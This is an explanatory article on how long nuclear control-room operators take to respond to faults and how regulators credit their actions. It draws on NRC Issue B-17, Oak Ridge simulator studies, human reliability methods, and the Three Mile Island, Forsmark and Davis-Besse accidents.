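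The NRC's draft guide *Demonstrating the Feasibility And Reliability Of Operator Manual Actions* (2006) covers fires in which workers may have to operate equipment outside the control room. It draws on the 1994 standard, among other sources, but is more precise about evidence, distinguishing a feasible action from a reliable one. An action is feasible if a crew succeeds in one of three attempts. To call it reliable, the owner must show that different crews can repeat it dependably within the time available, under somewhat different conditions. The guide calls for timed demonstrations in which people carry out as much of the action as possible.

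This broader approach is now part of the NRC's routine review of control rooms. Earlier guidance concentrated on the human actions that contribute most to a plant's calculated risk. The NRC's *Standard Review Plan 18.0 Human Factors Engineering* (2016) adds the actions that designers credit in accident analysis, whatever their contribution to risk. The plan is guidance for NRC staff. Applicants don't have to comply with it, but they must explain where their approach differs and why it is acceptable.

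### Why the United States never made the rule binding

In 1978 the NRC opened Issue B-17 to decide how long a plant should manage before its operators had to act, and whether owners should automate some of the operators' actions. B-17 could have led to a binding time limit for every American reactor. The NRC later merged it with Issue 27, which covered much the same question about manual and automatic actions.

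In March 1982 the NRC's staff estimated what such a requirement would achieve. They measured the benefit in man-rem, a unit of radiation dose added up over everyone exposed. One man-rem could be one person receiving 1 rem (10 millisieverts) or a thousand people receiving a thousandth of that each. The staff put the total risk from American plants over their remaining lives at 280,000 man-rem, and assumed that operator error accounted for 40 percent of it:

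280,000 × 0.40 = 112,000 man-rem.

They assigned half of this, 56,000 man-rem, to the short period just after an accident begins and half to the longer recovery.

For the short period, the staff assumed that operators took 10 percent of the emergency actions and that the new rule would automate half of those. They also assumed that a trained operator under high stress fails once in 100 attempts, and an automatic control once in 10,000. Automation would therefore prevent 99 percent of the failures in the actions it took over. The NRC recorded only the assumptions and the results, but this calculation connects them:

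56,000 × 0.10 × 0.50 × 0.99 ≈ 2,800 man-rem.

In the longer recovery, operators took half of the actions, and the rule would automate a fifth of those. With less stress, the staff assumed, an operator fails only once in 1,000 attempts, so automation would prevent 90 percent of the failures:

56,000 × 0.50 × 0.20 × 0.90 ≈ 5,000 man-rem.

The staff estimated that the rule would avert a total dose of 7,800 man-rem, or about 55 for each of 143 plants. They assumed that an average core melt would cause a dose of 5 million man-rem, and calculated that the rule would prevent about one core melt in every 2.6 million years of reactor operation.

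On the cost side, the staff allowed a person-year of design work for each plant, $14.3 million in all. New equipment would cost $500,000 at an older plant and $250,000 at a newer one, where other rules already required some automation. That added $53.7 million. The NRC would spend another $4 million developing the criteria and reviewing the changes. The cost per unit of dose avoided was therefore

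$72 million ÷ 7,800 ≈ $9,200 per man-rem.

This gave the issue a medium priority. The staff warned that a more careful analysis could raise or lower the score by a factor of 10 to 100.

One step in the arithmetic may make automation look more expensive than it was. The 56,000 man-rem in each period already represents only the risk from operator error, so multiplying it by the operators' share of the actions, 10 or 50 percent, seems to reduce it twice for the same reason. Without that step, the rule would avoid about 37,800 man-rem at a cost of about $1,900 each. On the other hand, the staff left out the harm and expense of *spurious trips*, in which automatic equipment acts when there is no danger, and assumed that the new controls would cost no more to maintain than the manual ones they replaced. The failure rates were also assumptions, so the estimate is better treated as a reason for further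 study than as a measurement of what automation was worth. The staff did recommend a more rigorous analysis once the criteria were ready.

The NRC hoped that the revised standard would provide those criteria. In 1995 its staff proposed to settle B-17 by endorsing the 1994 edition. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a group of experts that advises the NRC, opposed this because the technical basis for the standard was not available for review, so it could not check where the times came from. Beare and colleagues had called the draft's constants arbitrary 13 years earlier. The staff agreed to look for another way to close the issue.

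By then the NRC had spent years on a different approach. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, in which a reactor in Pennsylvania partly melted, it had strengthened operator training and licensing, set minimum staffing levels, and required simulators that matched the operators' own plants. Plants had adopted symptom-based procedures, which tell operators how to respond to the readings they see without first identifying the accident. Every plant had also completed a study of its own risks.

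In March 2000 the staff concluded that these measures dealt with the original concern, and the NRC closed B-17 with no new or revised requirements. The staff also argued that, under existing rules, requiring more automation would not be cost-effective or make the public substantially safer. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards supported both positions in *Proposed Resolution of Generic Issue B-17* (2000). The measures gave operators a better chance of acting correctly and in time, but did not establish how long a plant had to manage without operator action, as a time limit would have.

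The committee was still concerned about the standard because it understood that the NRC might endorse the 1994 edition for owners who wanted to rely on manual actions in place of automatic equipment. The American Nuclear Society had intended this as one of the edition's uses, since its scope includes deciding when a design change removes the need for an automatic action. An owner could therefore use the table to justify less automation, whereas B-17 had begun as an attempt to decide whether plants needed more. The committee asked to see the staff's evaluation of the standard before the NRC endorsed it for that purpose.

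## How quickly and reliably do control-room crews respond?

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards could not check where the American standard's minimum times came from. The NRC had already funded a programme at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, from 1978 to 1984, to measure how long operators take to respond. In its simulator exercises, most crews took their first correct action within seconds or a few minutes. But boiling water reactor crews left out about one in 20 required steps, and plant records suggested that experienced crews in working plants responded much more slowly than those in the simulator.

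### Ten malfunctions in a simulator

Beare and colleagues tested 24 teams of three to five members, drawn from three power companies, in a replica of a boiling water reactor's control room. Most members were licensed operators on a regular refresher course. Over four days, each team faced up to ten malfunctions mixed in with other training exercises. Nobody told the operators which malfunction was coming, and the instructor did not help them.

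A computer recorded the position of every switch four times a second. The researchers measured the time from the first alarm to the first significant action that the plant's procedures called for. For two of the faults they measured from the fault itself, because the instruments showed signs of trouble before any alarm sounded. Observers were also meant to note when each crew recognised the problem, but they gave up because they couldn't follow four people acting at once. The measured times therefore combine noticing, diagnosing and deciding.

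The table compares the results with the diagnosis times in the draft standard. About half the teams should act within the median time, and 95 percent within the 95th percentile.

| Malfunction | Median | 95th percentile | Diagnosis time in the draft standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel damage | 7 s | 22 s | 20 min |
| Turbine trip | 17 s | 54 s | 5 min |
| Feedwater pump trip | 10 s | 55 s | 5 min |
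| Loss of off-site power | 12 s | 55 s | 10 min |
| Loss of shutdown cooling | 7 s | 57 s | 5 min |
| Feedwater controller failure* | 12 s | 69 s | 5 min |
| Radioactivity in a cooling circuit | 1 min 52 s | 4 min 57 s | 5 min |
| Condenser tube leak | 1 min 15 s | 5 min 22 s | 5 min |
| Relief valve stuck open | 1 min 29 s | 5 min 50 s | 10 min |
| Loss of condenser vacuum* | 3 min 5 s | 6 min 27 s | 5 min |

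*Timed from the start of the fault.

The 95th-percentile response time was about a minute or less for six of the malfunctions and between five and six and a half minutes for the other four. Two of those four, the tube leak and the loss of vacuum, exceeded the time in the draft, but neither is strong evidence that the draft's time was too short. Beare and colleagues read the percentiles off curves fitted to the teams' times, and no team actually took five minutes to respond to the tube leak. Four teams took more than five minutes to respond to the loss of vacuum, but their times include the period before anyone noticed it.

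### Clear and unclear signals

The draft standard allowed the most time, 20 minutes, for the rarest and most dangerous events. Fuel damage was the only such event in the exercises, and crews responded to it fastest. One event isn't enough to judge whether 20 minutes is right for the whole class, but the differences in response time between the ten malfunctions follow a pattern that has little to do with danger.

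Crews acted quickly when the signal was sudden and unambiguous. Fuel damage set off a specific alarm and tripped the reactor, and every operator had memorised what to do after a trip. When the simulated plant lost off-site power, relays behind the control panels closed with a loud bang and a row of alarms followed.

The slow events required some diagnosis. An alarm indicated that a relief valve might be leaking steam, but someone had to leave the main control board and read a temperature recorder on a back panel to identify the valve. For the tube leak, operators had to compare several instruments to identify the faulty condenser. The loss of vacuum first appeared as a slow fall in the generator's output, shown on a digital display that flickered slightly whenever a digit changed. All but one of the teams responded to the loss of vacuum before the alarm, but typically only after three minutes.

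Beare and colleagues concluded that response time depends so heavily on the particular task that it is hard to predict for a new one. This is a problem for a design standard because its users mostly need times for tasks that nobody has yet performed. They thought the most important part of the draft was a different clause, which called for information clear enough that an operator could see the need for an action "without significant diagnosis."

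### Shock, diagnosis and action

The draft standard divides a crew's response into two stages, diagnosing the event and then acting. Before the first stage, for a short period after the alarm, operators are in a state of shock and less able to respond correctly.

Beare and colleagues inferred this sequence from the draft because specialists had no generally accepted model of operator behaviour in an emergency. They used it to organise the experiment but expected it to need revision. The simulator results supported operators' reports that they often act before finishing a diagnosis. In the six fast events, median times ranged from 7 to 17 seconds, which hardly leaves time to open a written procedure, so the crews were probably working from memory.

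The exercises could not show whether the period of shock is real, because operators in a simulator expect something to go wrong at any minute. When the feedwater controller failed, eight teams responded before the alarm sounded, about eight seconds into the event. The researchers attributed this to the crews' alertness and doubted that so many operators would react as fast on an ordinary shift.

Operators in the simulator also didn't have to worry about shutting down a real plant unnecessarily. That worry can make operators hesitate when the evidence is ambiguous or builds up slowly.

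### Missed steps

Beare and colleagues also counted how often crews failed to operate a control that a procedure named and required in every case. Crews missed 33 of 614 such operations, or 5.4 percent. Swain and Guttmann, who were then drafting a handbook on human error for the NRC, had estimated 0.3 percent for omitting an item in a written procedure.

The miss rate differed greatly between companies. Teams from the plant that the simulator copied missed 3.1 percent, while teams from the second company missed 10.4 percent. The third company's three teams missed none, even though the control room was unfamiliar to them too, so unfamiliarity can't fully explain the difference.

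The 5.4 percent counts omissions, many of them minor housekeeping, so it is not the chance that a crew would lose control of an accident. A crew that skipped one step involving four switches scored four errors. But the researchers did not count wrong actions, such as turning off a pump that the plant needed, because there were too many possibilities to list in advance.

The events with the fastest responses tended to have more omissions, perhaps because the operators relied on memory and didn't consult the procedures. But when teams were compared, five of the six fastest missed nothing. Neither pattern was statistically strong. Beare and colleagues concluded that enough time is necessary for a reliable response but doesn't guarantee one, and that a time standard should not be the only test for relying on an operator.

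### From a first action to a full recovery

A crew's first correct action may come long before the plant is under control, or too late to prevent what the crew was trying to prevent. In the feedwater controller exercise, the reactor overfilled unless someone took manual control. One team's first counted action came after only 23 seconds, but the high water level had already tripped the reactor, and the action was part of the response to the trip. Seven other teams also failed to prevent the trip.

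The size of the teams probably helped as well. Most plants had two or three people in charge of a reactor, while most of the simulator teams had four. The clock stopped when any one of them acted. If each person has an even chance of being faster than average, the chance that at least one member of a team of four is faster than average is

1 − (1/2)⁴ ≈ 94 percent.

For a team of two it is 75 percent. This assumes that they work independently, which colleagues in a control room don't quite do.

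Oak Ridge's later experiments used broader measures. *Collection and Analysis of Training Simulator Data* (Krois and Haas, 1985) describes two of them, one with 16 boiling water reactor crews and the other with 20 pressurised water reactor crews, each facing four accident sequences. The researchers scored whether operators began each task, completed its steps and met its goal, and how long the reactor spent outside its preferred limits. Crews led by more experienced supervisors did not perform significantly better overall. In the boiling water experiment, crews with less experienced supervisors tended to finish their tasks sooner.

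### Simulators and working plants

The programme had begun with pressurised water reactors. Ten teams of trainees faced seven events and omitted 7.6 percent of the required operations. In *1982 Pressurized Water Reactor (PWR) Simulator Exercises*, Crowe, Beare and colleagues (1983) tested another 24 teams, all licensed operators from one company, on 14 events. Krois and Haas report that, across the simulator exercises for both types of reactor, crews omitted about 5 percent of the required steps, and that response times again appeared unrelated to the severity of the event.

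The researchers knew from the start that simulator times might be too short, so they planned to check them against real events. They searched the reports that plants send to the NRC, visited the sites and used the plants' logs to reconstruct who had done what. For boiling water reactors, experienced crews were six to seven times faster in the simulator than in the field.

For pressurised water reactors the result was less clear. Relatively inexperienced operators in the simulator took at least as long as operators in the field. The times were closer when the researchers later used field records from the plant that the simulator copied. Krois and Haas call the findings suggestive but not conclusive, so an engineer could not safely apply a factor of six or seven to every plant.

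The field records were also crude, because operators usually wrote down times to the nearest minute, often some time after the event. That makes little difference for a response that takes 20 minutes, but it could easily distort a comparison involving one that takes 10 seconds.

Even so, the gap between simulator and plant depended on the kind of event. Beare, Dorris and Kozinsky (1982), in *Response times of nuclear power plant operations*, compared sudden events with ones that develop slowly. In the field, they found that operators typically took much longer to respond to slow events than to sudden ones, and that response times to slow events varied much more. They found no such difference in the simulator, and suspected that real faults arise in a wide variety of circumstances that the exercises had not reproduced.

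They also found that the 95th percentile response time averaged about five times the median. To cover nearly all crews, a designer would therefore have to allow several times as long as a typical crew takes.

In *Safety-Related Operator Actions*, the programme's final report (1984), Kozinsky, Gray and colleagues acknowledged that the earlier work had left two basic questions open: what people need to do in each event, and what the rest of the system should be doing meanwhile. They proposed a computer model to predict response times for events that nobody had tested. The model simulates operators detecting a fault, working out what it means, operating the equipment and correcting their mistakes, and it produces a range of completion times with a probability for each. Its weak point is that it represents the plant as a simple delay before the safety limit is reached.

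### How available time becomes a probability of failure

The time tests in the American standard give a yes or no answer, but a plant's probability study needs the chance that the operators will fail. Specialists in *human reliability analysis* estimate that chance. One of their main tools is the *time-reliability curve*, which shows how the chance that a crew has not yet responded falls as time passes.

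Weston, Whitehead and Graves (1987) explain the usual procedure in *Recovery Actions in PRA for the Risk Methods Integration and Evaluation Program*. The analyst divides the operators' task into a diagnosis phase and an action phase and estimates the chance of failure in each, using a time-reliability curve for diagnosis and tables of human error for action. The analyst then combines the two estimates and multiplies the result by the probability of the equipment failures that required the operators to step in.

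The Oak Ridge results can illustrate the method. Take the condenser tube leak, with its median of 75 seconds and 95th percentile of 322 seconds, and suppose that a plant gives the crew 10 minutes to respond. Beare and colleagues found that response times roughly follow a *log-normal distribution*, in which the logarithms of the times form the familiar bell curve. In a bell curve, the 95th percentile lies 1.645 standard deviations above the middle, so one standard deviation here is

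ln(322 ÷ 75) ÷ 1.645 ≈ 0.89.

Ten minutes is 600 seconds, which lies

ln(600 ÷ 75) ÷ 0.89 ≈ 2.3

standard deviations above the middle. About 1 percent of a bell curve lies beyond that point, so the estimated chance that a crew has done nothing after 10 minutes is about 1 percent. The same calculation for other times gives a simple time-reliability curve.

| Time available | Chance of no response |
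|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 30 percent |
| 5 minutes | 6 percent |
| 10 minutes | 1 percent |
| 30 minutes | 0.02 percent |

Now suppose that a crew that has made the right diagnosis still has a 1 percent chance of carrying out the action wrongly. The total chance of failure with 10 minutes available is

0.01 + (0.99 × 0.01) ≈ 2 percent.

A fault that would damage the plant once in 1,000 years without the operators would do so about once in 50,000 years with their help. If the crew has 30 minutes, its chance of failure falls to about 1 percent, nearly all of it from mistakes in carrying out the action. Even more time would hardly help, so the designer would do better to simplify the action or make mistakes easier to correct.

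The last row of the table deserves little trust. Only 21 teams faced the tube leak, and the slowest took 299 seconds to respond, so every value beyond five minutes comes from the assumed shape of the curve. The choice between simulator and field data matters even more. If real crews took six times as long as simulator crews, the chance of no response after 30 minutes would equal the simulator's figure for 5 minutes, which is 6 percent, or about 300 times the table's value for 30 minutes.

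### Expert opinion and simulator data

The best-known method of human reliability analysis is THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, which Swain and Guttmann set out in the *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications*. It uses one general time-reliability curve for diagnosis, with rules for adjusting it to a particular plant's conditions. According to Weston and colleagues, the curve came mainly from expert opinion. Some other methods use three curves, and the analyst must judge whether a task depends on practised skill, following rules or reasoning from knowledge of the plant.

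THERP is still in use. The consultancy Jensen Hughes (2020) judged that THERP's treatment of carrying out an action suits many situations in nuclear plants, but noted that THERP itself describes its time-reliability curve as "wildly speculative."

Weston and colleagues tested whether expert judgement could sort tasks into the right curves. They asked instructors and operators to rate how hard it was to recognise various problems and decide what to do about them. They then compared the ratings with crews' times in the simulator of the LaSalle plant in Illinois. The ratings were inconsistent and had little or no relation to the times. The researchers pointed out that this casts doubt on every method that relies mainly on such judgements.

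The researchers then took a different approach. They ran LaSalle crews through the accidents that a preliminary study had identified as the plant's greatest risks, and grouped the operators' actions by type of task, such as starting a system by hand before its automatic signal arrived. When statistical tests showed that the times within a group belonged together, they fitted a single curve to them. This produced ten curves based on measured times.

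These curves have a firmer basis than opinion, but they describe crews from one plant in its training simulator. The method also leaves out random wrong actions that fall entirely outside the procedures, so such a curve can be used to estimate how likely a crew is to act late but is of little use for estimating how likely it is to make matters worse.

### What newer methods changed

Time has since become one of many factors in human reliability analysis. The NRC developed a family of methods called IDHEAS, the Integrated Human Event Analysis System, to make the analysis more realistic and easier to follow, and to reduce the differences between analysts who study the same event. In the version for accidents that start while a reactor is at power, the analyst draws a diagram of what the crew has to do and where it could go wrong, and uses a separate model for uncertainty about time.

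In another version, the NRC lists conditions that can affect performance, including time pressure, stress, familiarity with the situation, interruptions, fatigue, staffing, training and the reliability of the information. This fits what Oak Ridge found. A crew with ten minutes and a clear alarm may be more reliable than one with twenty minutes and a flickering display, and a single curve of reliability against time can't show that.

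The error probabilities still depend partly on judgement. A panel of experts estimated them for the at-power version. *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Human Reliability Data (IDHEAS-DATA)* (Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra, 2021) collects data on human error from published research to strengthen the evidence. This gives analysts far more to draw on than a few simulator exercises, though much of what people do in other settings may not apply to a reactor control room.

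Researchers have also tested the methods for assessing crews' actions. At the Halden Reactor Project in Norway, real crews responded to simulated accidents while separate teams of analysts assessed the same actions using different methods. The experimenters could then compare the assessments with what the crews did. Another test used records of 23 licensed crews from four plants in two countries, who had faced ten emergency scenarios. From these records, researchers could extract average times, the variation between crews and how close the crews came to failing. A designer would need all three, since an average alone doesn't show how slow the slowest crews are.

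New plants also have computer screens instead of the panels of switches, dials and alarm lights that the Oak Ridge crews used. Kim, of the Korea Institute of Nuclear Safety, argued that digital technology had changed the operators' surroundings enough to require a new way of estimating diagnosis errors. One step in Kim's approach is to adjust an existing time-reliability curve statistically as new data arrive. When data are scarce, the result still depends heavily on the old curve.

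### Why Britain keeps the 30 minutes

Britain's half hour does not come from any of these measurements. In the November 2024 edition of its guide, ONR explains that it did not derive the figure from an analysis of how long operators need, because the answer would differ for each event and would also depend on the plant's design, how its owner runs it and what support the operators have. The Oak Ridge results support this, since the median response ranged from 7 seconds to more than 3 minutes even among ten malfunctions in one simulator.

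ONR keeps the figure because it assumes that operators are most likely to err just after an event begins. Oak Ridge's evidence for this is modest. Omissions were more common in the events that crews answered fastest, but the pattern was weak and the researchers did not measure wrong actions. The exercises also lacked the surprise and fear that would make early mistakes more likely, so they could not test the assumption properly.

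The 30-minute figure is also useful early in a design, before there is a finished control room in which to time a crew. An engineer can use it, for example, to decide how much water a tank should hold. ONR accepts that designers have to start from cautious assumptions, which they test and validate later.

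## May operators act before the window ends, and does it help?

ONR gives operators no credit in the first half hour because it expects most errors to happen then, but it still lets them use the controls. They may add to what the automatic systems are doing, but the design should stop them from undoing it. At Three Mile Island in 1979, operators turned down emergency cooling that the reactor needed, and much of the fuel was badly damaged. At Forsmark in 2006 and Davis-Besse in 1985, operators restored failed equipment within half an hour.

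### What the rules allow

The table shows what ONR expects operators to be able to do at each stage of an event. Operators may start a system early only if doing so does not weaken the automatic response overall.

| Protection signal | Safety system | What the operator should be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| Not yet active | Not yet started | Start it early |
| Active | Failed or performing badly | Restore it, or reach a safe state another way |
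| Active | Working correctly | Nothing that stops or weakens it |
| Cleared | Still running | Turn it down or stop it |

A company may also want its operators to act early for commercial reasons. ONR accepts this if the company can show that the actions could not counteract a safety system that is working correctly.

Under the matching European clause, from WENRA, the reactor protection system "shall not prevent operators from taking correct actions" in a design basis accident. The two rules are compatible as written, but a protection system can't determine whether an action is correct, only compare measurements with limits. The British rule therefore relies on whether the signal is active and whether the system has responded, both of which equipment can check.

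Operators need the same information. When a safety case relies on them to support a safety system in the first 30 minutes, ONR wants the control room to show directly whether the plant needs the system and whether the system has worked. The display should also show if conditions have gone beyond what the system can handle.

### Three Mile Island

Unit 2 at Three Mile Island, a pressurised water reactor, was running at 97 percent power at 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979 when the pumps feeding its steam generators stopped. The water in the reactor circuit heated and expanded, and a relief valve opened to let out steam. The valve should have closed within seconds, but it stuck open.

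| Time after the pumps stopped | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 s | The reactor trips |
| 13 s | The relief valve should close but sticks open |
| 48 s | The water level in the pressurizer starts to rise, while the pressure keeps falling |
| 2 min | Two emergency injection pumps start automatically |
| About 4½ min | An operator stops one pump and throttles the other |
| 5½ min | Water in the reactor circuit starts to boil |
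| 8 min | An operator finds two closed valves and restores water to the steam generators |
| 1 h 13 min | Operators begin to shut down the pumps that circulate water through the core |
| 2 h 22 min | Operators close a backup valve and stop the leak |

The *pressurizer* is a tank connected to the reactor circuit that holds water with a cushion of steam above it. The operators used its water level to judge how much water the whole circuit held. They had learned never to let the tank fill, because without the steam cushion the pressure is hard to control and can damage the plant. When the level rose quickly after the injection pumps started, the operator at the controls concluded that the pumps were adding too much water.

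In fact the circuit was emptying through the open valve at the top of the pressurizer, while steam forming in the reactor pushed water up into that tank. A control panel light showed that the electric power holding the valve open had gone off, so the operators assumed that the valve had closed. The pipe below the valve was hot, which should have warned them, but a small leak usually kept it hot. More than 100 alarms went off within minutes.

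The falling pressure was the best evidence against their interpretation, but the operators had never seen the pressure fall while the level rose, either at the plant or in a simulator. Derivan was the shift supervisor at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio 18 months earlier, when an event there began in almost the same way. He describes it in *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*. As the title suggests, the mistake at Three Mile Island came largely from training.

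The amounts of water involved show why throttling the pumps did so much harm. In the first 100 minutes, about 32,000 gallons (120,000 litres) left the circuit through the relief valve and a drain line that the operators had opened. The average loss was

32,000 ÷ 100 = 320 gallons a minute.

The operator cut the flow from the injection pumps from about 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. The comparison is only rough, because at full flow the pressure would have been higher and the leak faster. But the President's Commission that investigated the accident also concluded that the core would have escaped damage, even with the valve stuck open, if the operators had not throttled the pumps.

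A design that followed the British rule would probably have prevented this. The pumps had started when the pressure dropped sharply. When the operator cut them back, they were working and injection was still needed, because the pressure was still falling.

The same crew also opened two valves that someone had left closed or closed by mistake, which had kept emergency water from reaching the steam generators for eight minutes. Opening them did not significantly change the outcome, but it was the right thing to do, and a design that locked operators out completely for half an hour would have stopped the crew from doing it.

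### Forsmark

On 25 July 2006, a switching mistake outside the Forsmark 1 reactor in Sweden caused a short circuit in the high-voltage yard. Voltage at the plant's generators fell to about half its normal value and then rose to about 120 percent, according to an event notice published by the Laka Foundation, a Dutch documentation centre on nuclear energy. The surge disabled two of the plant's four battery-backed power supplies. All four emergency diesel generators started, but each needed its own battery-backed supply to connect to the plant, so the two whose supplies had failed could not deliver power.

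Swedish plants also follow a 30-minute rule. KSU (2007), the Swedish nuclear industry's training centre, describes it this way: "The operator can act, but does not need to do so." The Forsmark crew spent most of that time checking. They had lost some displays, including the indicators for half of the control rods. They completed their first checks within 45 seconds. At 5 minutes the shift manager started working through the emergency procedures, and at 8 minutes the crew concluded from the neutron detectors that all the rods must be in. At 14 minutes they confirmed that two of the four auxiliary feedwater circuits were supplying enough water.

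The first pass through the procedures took 20 minutes, and then the shift manager called the other operators together for a quick meeting. At 22 minutes they restored power by hand to the two dead parts of the electrical system. This brought back the missing displays and made more pumps available. At 45 minutes they confirmed that the reactor was stable.

Accounts differ on how the operators restored the power. KSU reports that they connected the two idle diesel generators. *Safety and Radiation Protection at Swedish Nuclear Power Plants 2006* (2007), by Sweden's nuclear safety and radiation protection regulators, SKI and SSI, reports that they reconnected power from outside the plant. Both give the time as 22 minutes.

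The repair increased the plant's safety margin, but the core's survival did not depend on it. SKI and SSI found that the core had enough cooling throughout. The water stayed at least 1.9 metres above the top of the core, and two working diesel generators out of four were enough by design. The plant's owner and SKI judged that even if all four parts of the emergency power system had failed, the crew could have connected them to the plant's normal supply by hand well before the core was damaged. The crew would have had to find power within 40 to 60 minutes only if the regional grid and all the diesel generators had also been unavailable.

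Forsmark therefore supports the 30-minute rule. The plant needed no operator action for 22 minutes, even with half of its emergency power unavailable, and the crew used that time to work out what had failed before they intervened.

An automatic system should have made the repair unnecessary. In 2005 the owner installed new devices to disconnect the generators when their frequency fell too low. The devices needed the three electrical phases to be connected in a particular order, but the order was wrong, and the tests after installation did not reveal the error. According to KSU, the two dead parts of the power system would have received power automatically if the devices had worked.

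SKI set conditions for restarting the reactor that covered both equipment and operators, according to a message published by the electricity exchange Nord Pool (2006). The owner had to make the battery-backed supply more resistant to surges and secure the supply from the diesel generators. It also had to keep the control room displays working during a loss of power and let operators control a backup gas turbine from the control room.

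### Davis-Besse

During the 1985 loss of feedwater at Davis-Besse, the plant needed its operators to act within the first half hour. The timeline comes from the NRC's inquiry report, *Loss of Main and Auxiliary Feedwater Event at the Davis-Besse Plant* (1985).

| Minutes after the first pump tripped | Event |
|---|---|
| 0:00 | One of the two main feedwater pumps trips |
| 0:30 | The reactor trips |
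| 0:31 | The main steam valves start to close on a false signal, cutting off steam to the other main pump |
| 6:04 | Low water in steam generator 1 sets off the automatic backup supply |
| 6:08 | An operator presses the wrong buttons and shuts off the backup supply to both steam generators |
| 6:13 | The low-water signal for steam generator 2 arrives but has no effect |
| 6:31–6:44 | Both backup pumps trip because their turbines run too fast |
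| 7:00 | The shift supervisor corrects the button error, but the valves stay shut |
| About 9:00 | Operators leave the control room to restore the equipment by hand |
| 16:30 | A small startup pump begins to supply water |
| 18:22–19:46 | The two backup pumps begin to supply water |

The operator who pressed the wrong buttons was trying to start a safety system by hand before it started automatically, which the British rules allow. Steam generators of this type can boil dry in as little as five minutes, and he had learned not to wait for the automatic start. Another operator described the practice to investigators as a kind of preventive medicine.

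The operator had to choose from five pairs of similar buttons near knee height on a back panel. He pressed the top pair, for low steam pressure, instead of the fourth, for low water level. Low pressure suggests a burst steam pipe, so each low-pressure button shut off water to one steam generator, and this signal took priority over the low-water signal. Pressing both buttons cut off water to both steam generators.

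Starting the system early could have saved at most five seconds, and only for one half of it. The automatic signal for one steam generator had come four seconds before he pressed the buttons, and the signal for the other came five seconds after.

The plant's owner, Toledo Edison, had told the NRC just over four months earlier that the buttons needed improvement, and planned to change them by late 1986. The operator had never used them before, and the simulator he trained on did not have them. But the NRC concluded that the mistake would have had no significant effect if the rest of the equipment had worked, because the supervisor corrected it within a minute. The backup system failed because its valves would not reopen and its pumps had tripped. The NRC's follow-up record, *Issue 122*, lists the possibility that both valves could fail for the same reason among the problems to consider for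 short-term action.

Operators then ran to locked rooms deep in the plant. The assistant shift supervisor took about four minutes to open four valves and install fuses to make the startup pump available, a job that had taken other operators 15 to 20 minutes in a walk-through.

An earlier analysis for Toledo Edison suggests how much this mattered. It found that without backup water or any operator action, the core would begin to emerge from the water about 37 minutes after a complete loss of feedwater. At Davis-Besse, all feedwater had stopped about five minutes after the first pump tripped. Restoring the first flow took about seven and a half minutes from the time operators left the control room. If they had waited until 30 minutes after the complete loss and then worked at the same speed, water would have returned after

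30 + 7.5 = 37.5 minutes.

The analysis assumed full power and a pessimistic amount of decay heat, so the real plant would probably have had longer. But waiting would have used up most or all of the margin. So many simultaneous failures were beyond the plant's design basis, so the 30-minute rule did not protect it.

### The cost of blocking operators

A lock that stops people from turning off a working safety system would have helped at Three Mile Island. The same lock could have done harm at Davis-Besse, where the shift supervisor had to cancel a signal that a colleague had sent by mistake. If the design had treated that signal like one from a pressure sensor and had not let anyone cancel it, both steam generators would have stayed cut off. ONR's rule avoids this in principle, because it protects only correct action by a safety system. But the designer still has to decide which signals people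 can cancel.

Automatic signals can be wrong too. At Davis-Besse, a false signal closed the main steam valves and cleared after about three seconds. Preparing the steam system to reopen the valves normally takes at least half an hour, so letting operators reset the signal would not have restored main feedwater in time.

Designers can allow an override based on elapsed time or on the state of the plant. A timer is simpler. Suppose the controls at Three Mile Island had prevented operators from throttling the injection pumps for 30 minutes after the pumps started. The core would have received far more water in that time, but the operators could then have made the same mistake, with the relief valve still open and the pressurizer level still misleading.

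A conditional rule would have worked better, provided it used the right measurement. Temperature and pressure together show how close the water is to boiling, so a rule based on them would have kept the pumps running. A rule that allowed throttling whenever the pressurizer was nearly full would have permitted the mistake. After the accident, American plants installed meters that show the margin to boiling, and the NRC found that they helped the crew at Davis-Besse.

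Some restrictions are physical. At Davis-Besse, operators could reset the tripped backup pumps only at the pumps, three levels below the control room. The two operators who went there had never done the job, and the NRC estimated that their difficulties delayed them by about five minutes. If the room had been unsafe to enter, nobody could have reset the pumps.

Until January 1985, operators could turn on the startup pump with a single switch in the control room. Toledo Edison then closed the pump's valves and removed its fuses, because a break in its pipes might have damaged the backup pumps in the same rooms. This precaution slowed the response to a different accident. The NRC also found that locked doors and valves could have seriously hampered the crew. One operator worried as he ran that his plastic key card might break, as other cards had.

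How easily people can undo an action also matters. During the Davis-Besse event, as at Three Mile Island, the relief valve on the pressurizer stuck open while its indicator suggested that it was closed. The operator did not know that the valve had failed, but he saw the pressure falling and closed the backup valve as a precaution, 24 seconds after the relief valve had opened. Two minutes later he reopened the backup valve, by which time the relief valve had closed. Closing the backup valve was a good early action even without a diagnosis, because it risked little and was easy to reverse.

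### Do people make most of their mistakes early?

The worst actions in these accidents came early, as ONR assumes, about four and a half minutes into Three Mile Island and six minutes into Davis-Besse. At Forsmark, the crew had trained for similar situations and made no comparable mistake in the first 22 minutes, despite the missing displays.

Later errors fit the assumption less well. The operators at Three Mile Island misunderstood the state of the reactor for more than four hours. More than an hour into the accident, the pumps that circulated water through the core began to shake. The operators shut them down without realising that steam in the water was the cause.

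At Davis-Besse, the emergency procedure called for a last-resort cooling method once both steam generators were dry, which happened about 14 minutes after the first pump tripped. This method releases radioactive water into the containment building and would have shut the plant for days. The shift supervisor held off because he expected the backup pumps to start soon and was reluctant to take such a drastic step. He also couldn't tell that the steam generators had met the procedure's definition of dry. One test was a water level below 8 inches, but the gauge ran from 0 to 250 inches, and the computer display that could have shown the trend was out of service.

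Three accidents can't show how the rate of error changes with time. Investigators study events in which something went badly wrong, and nobody counts the early actions that went well. The simulator studies don't settle the question either, because they counted missed steps but not wrong actions.

The cases suggest that time helps most when it brings new information or a second opinion. At Davis-Besse, the supervisor saw his colleague's mistake within a minute. At Three Mile Island, the four people on duty all misunderstood the situation in the same way, and the backup valve stayed open until after more staff had become involved. It is still unclear who prompted the crew to close it. An engineer from the reactor's manufacturer recalled asking about the valve on a conference call. One of the operators credited a supervisor arriving for the next shift, but also testified that the crew closed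 it because they could think of nothing else to try.

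## When does a process plant count on an operator answering an alarm?

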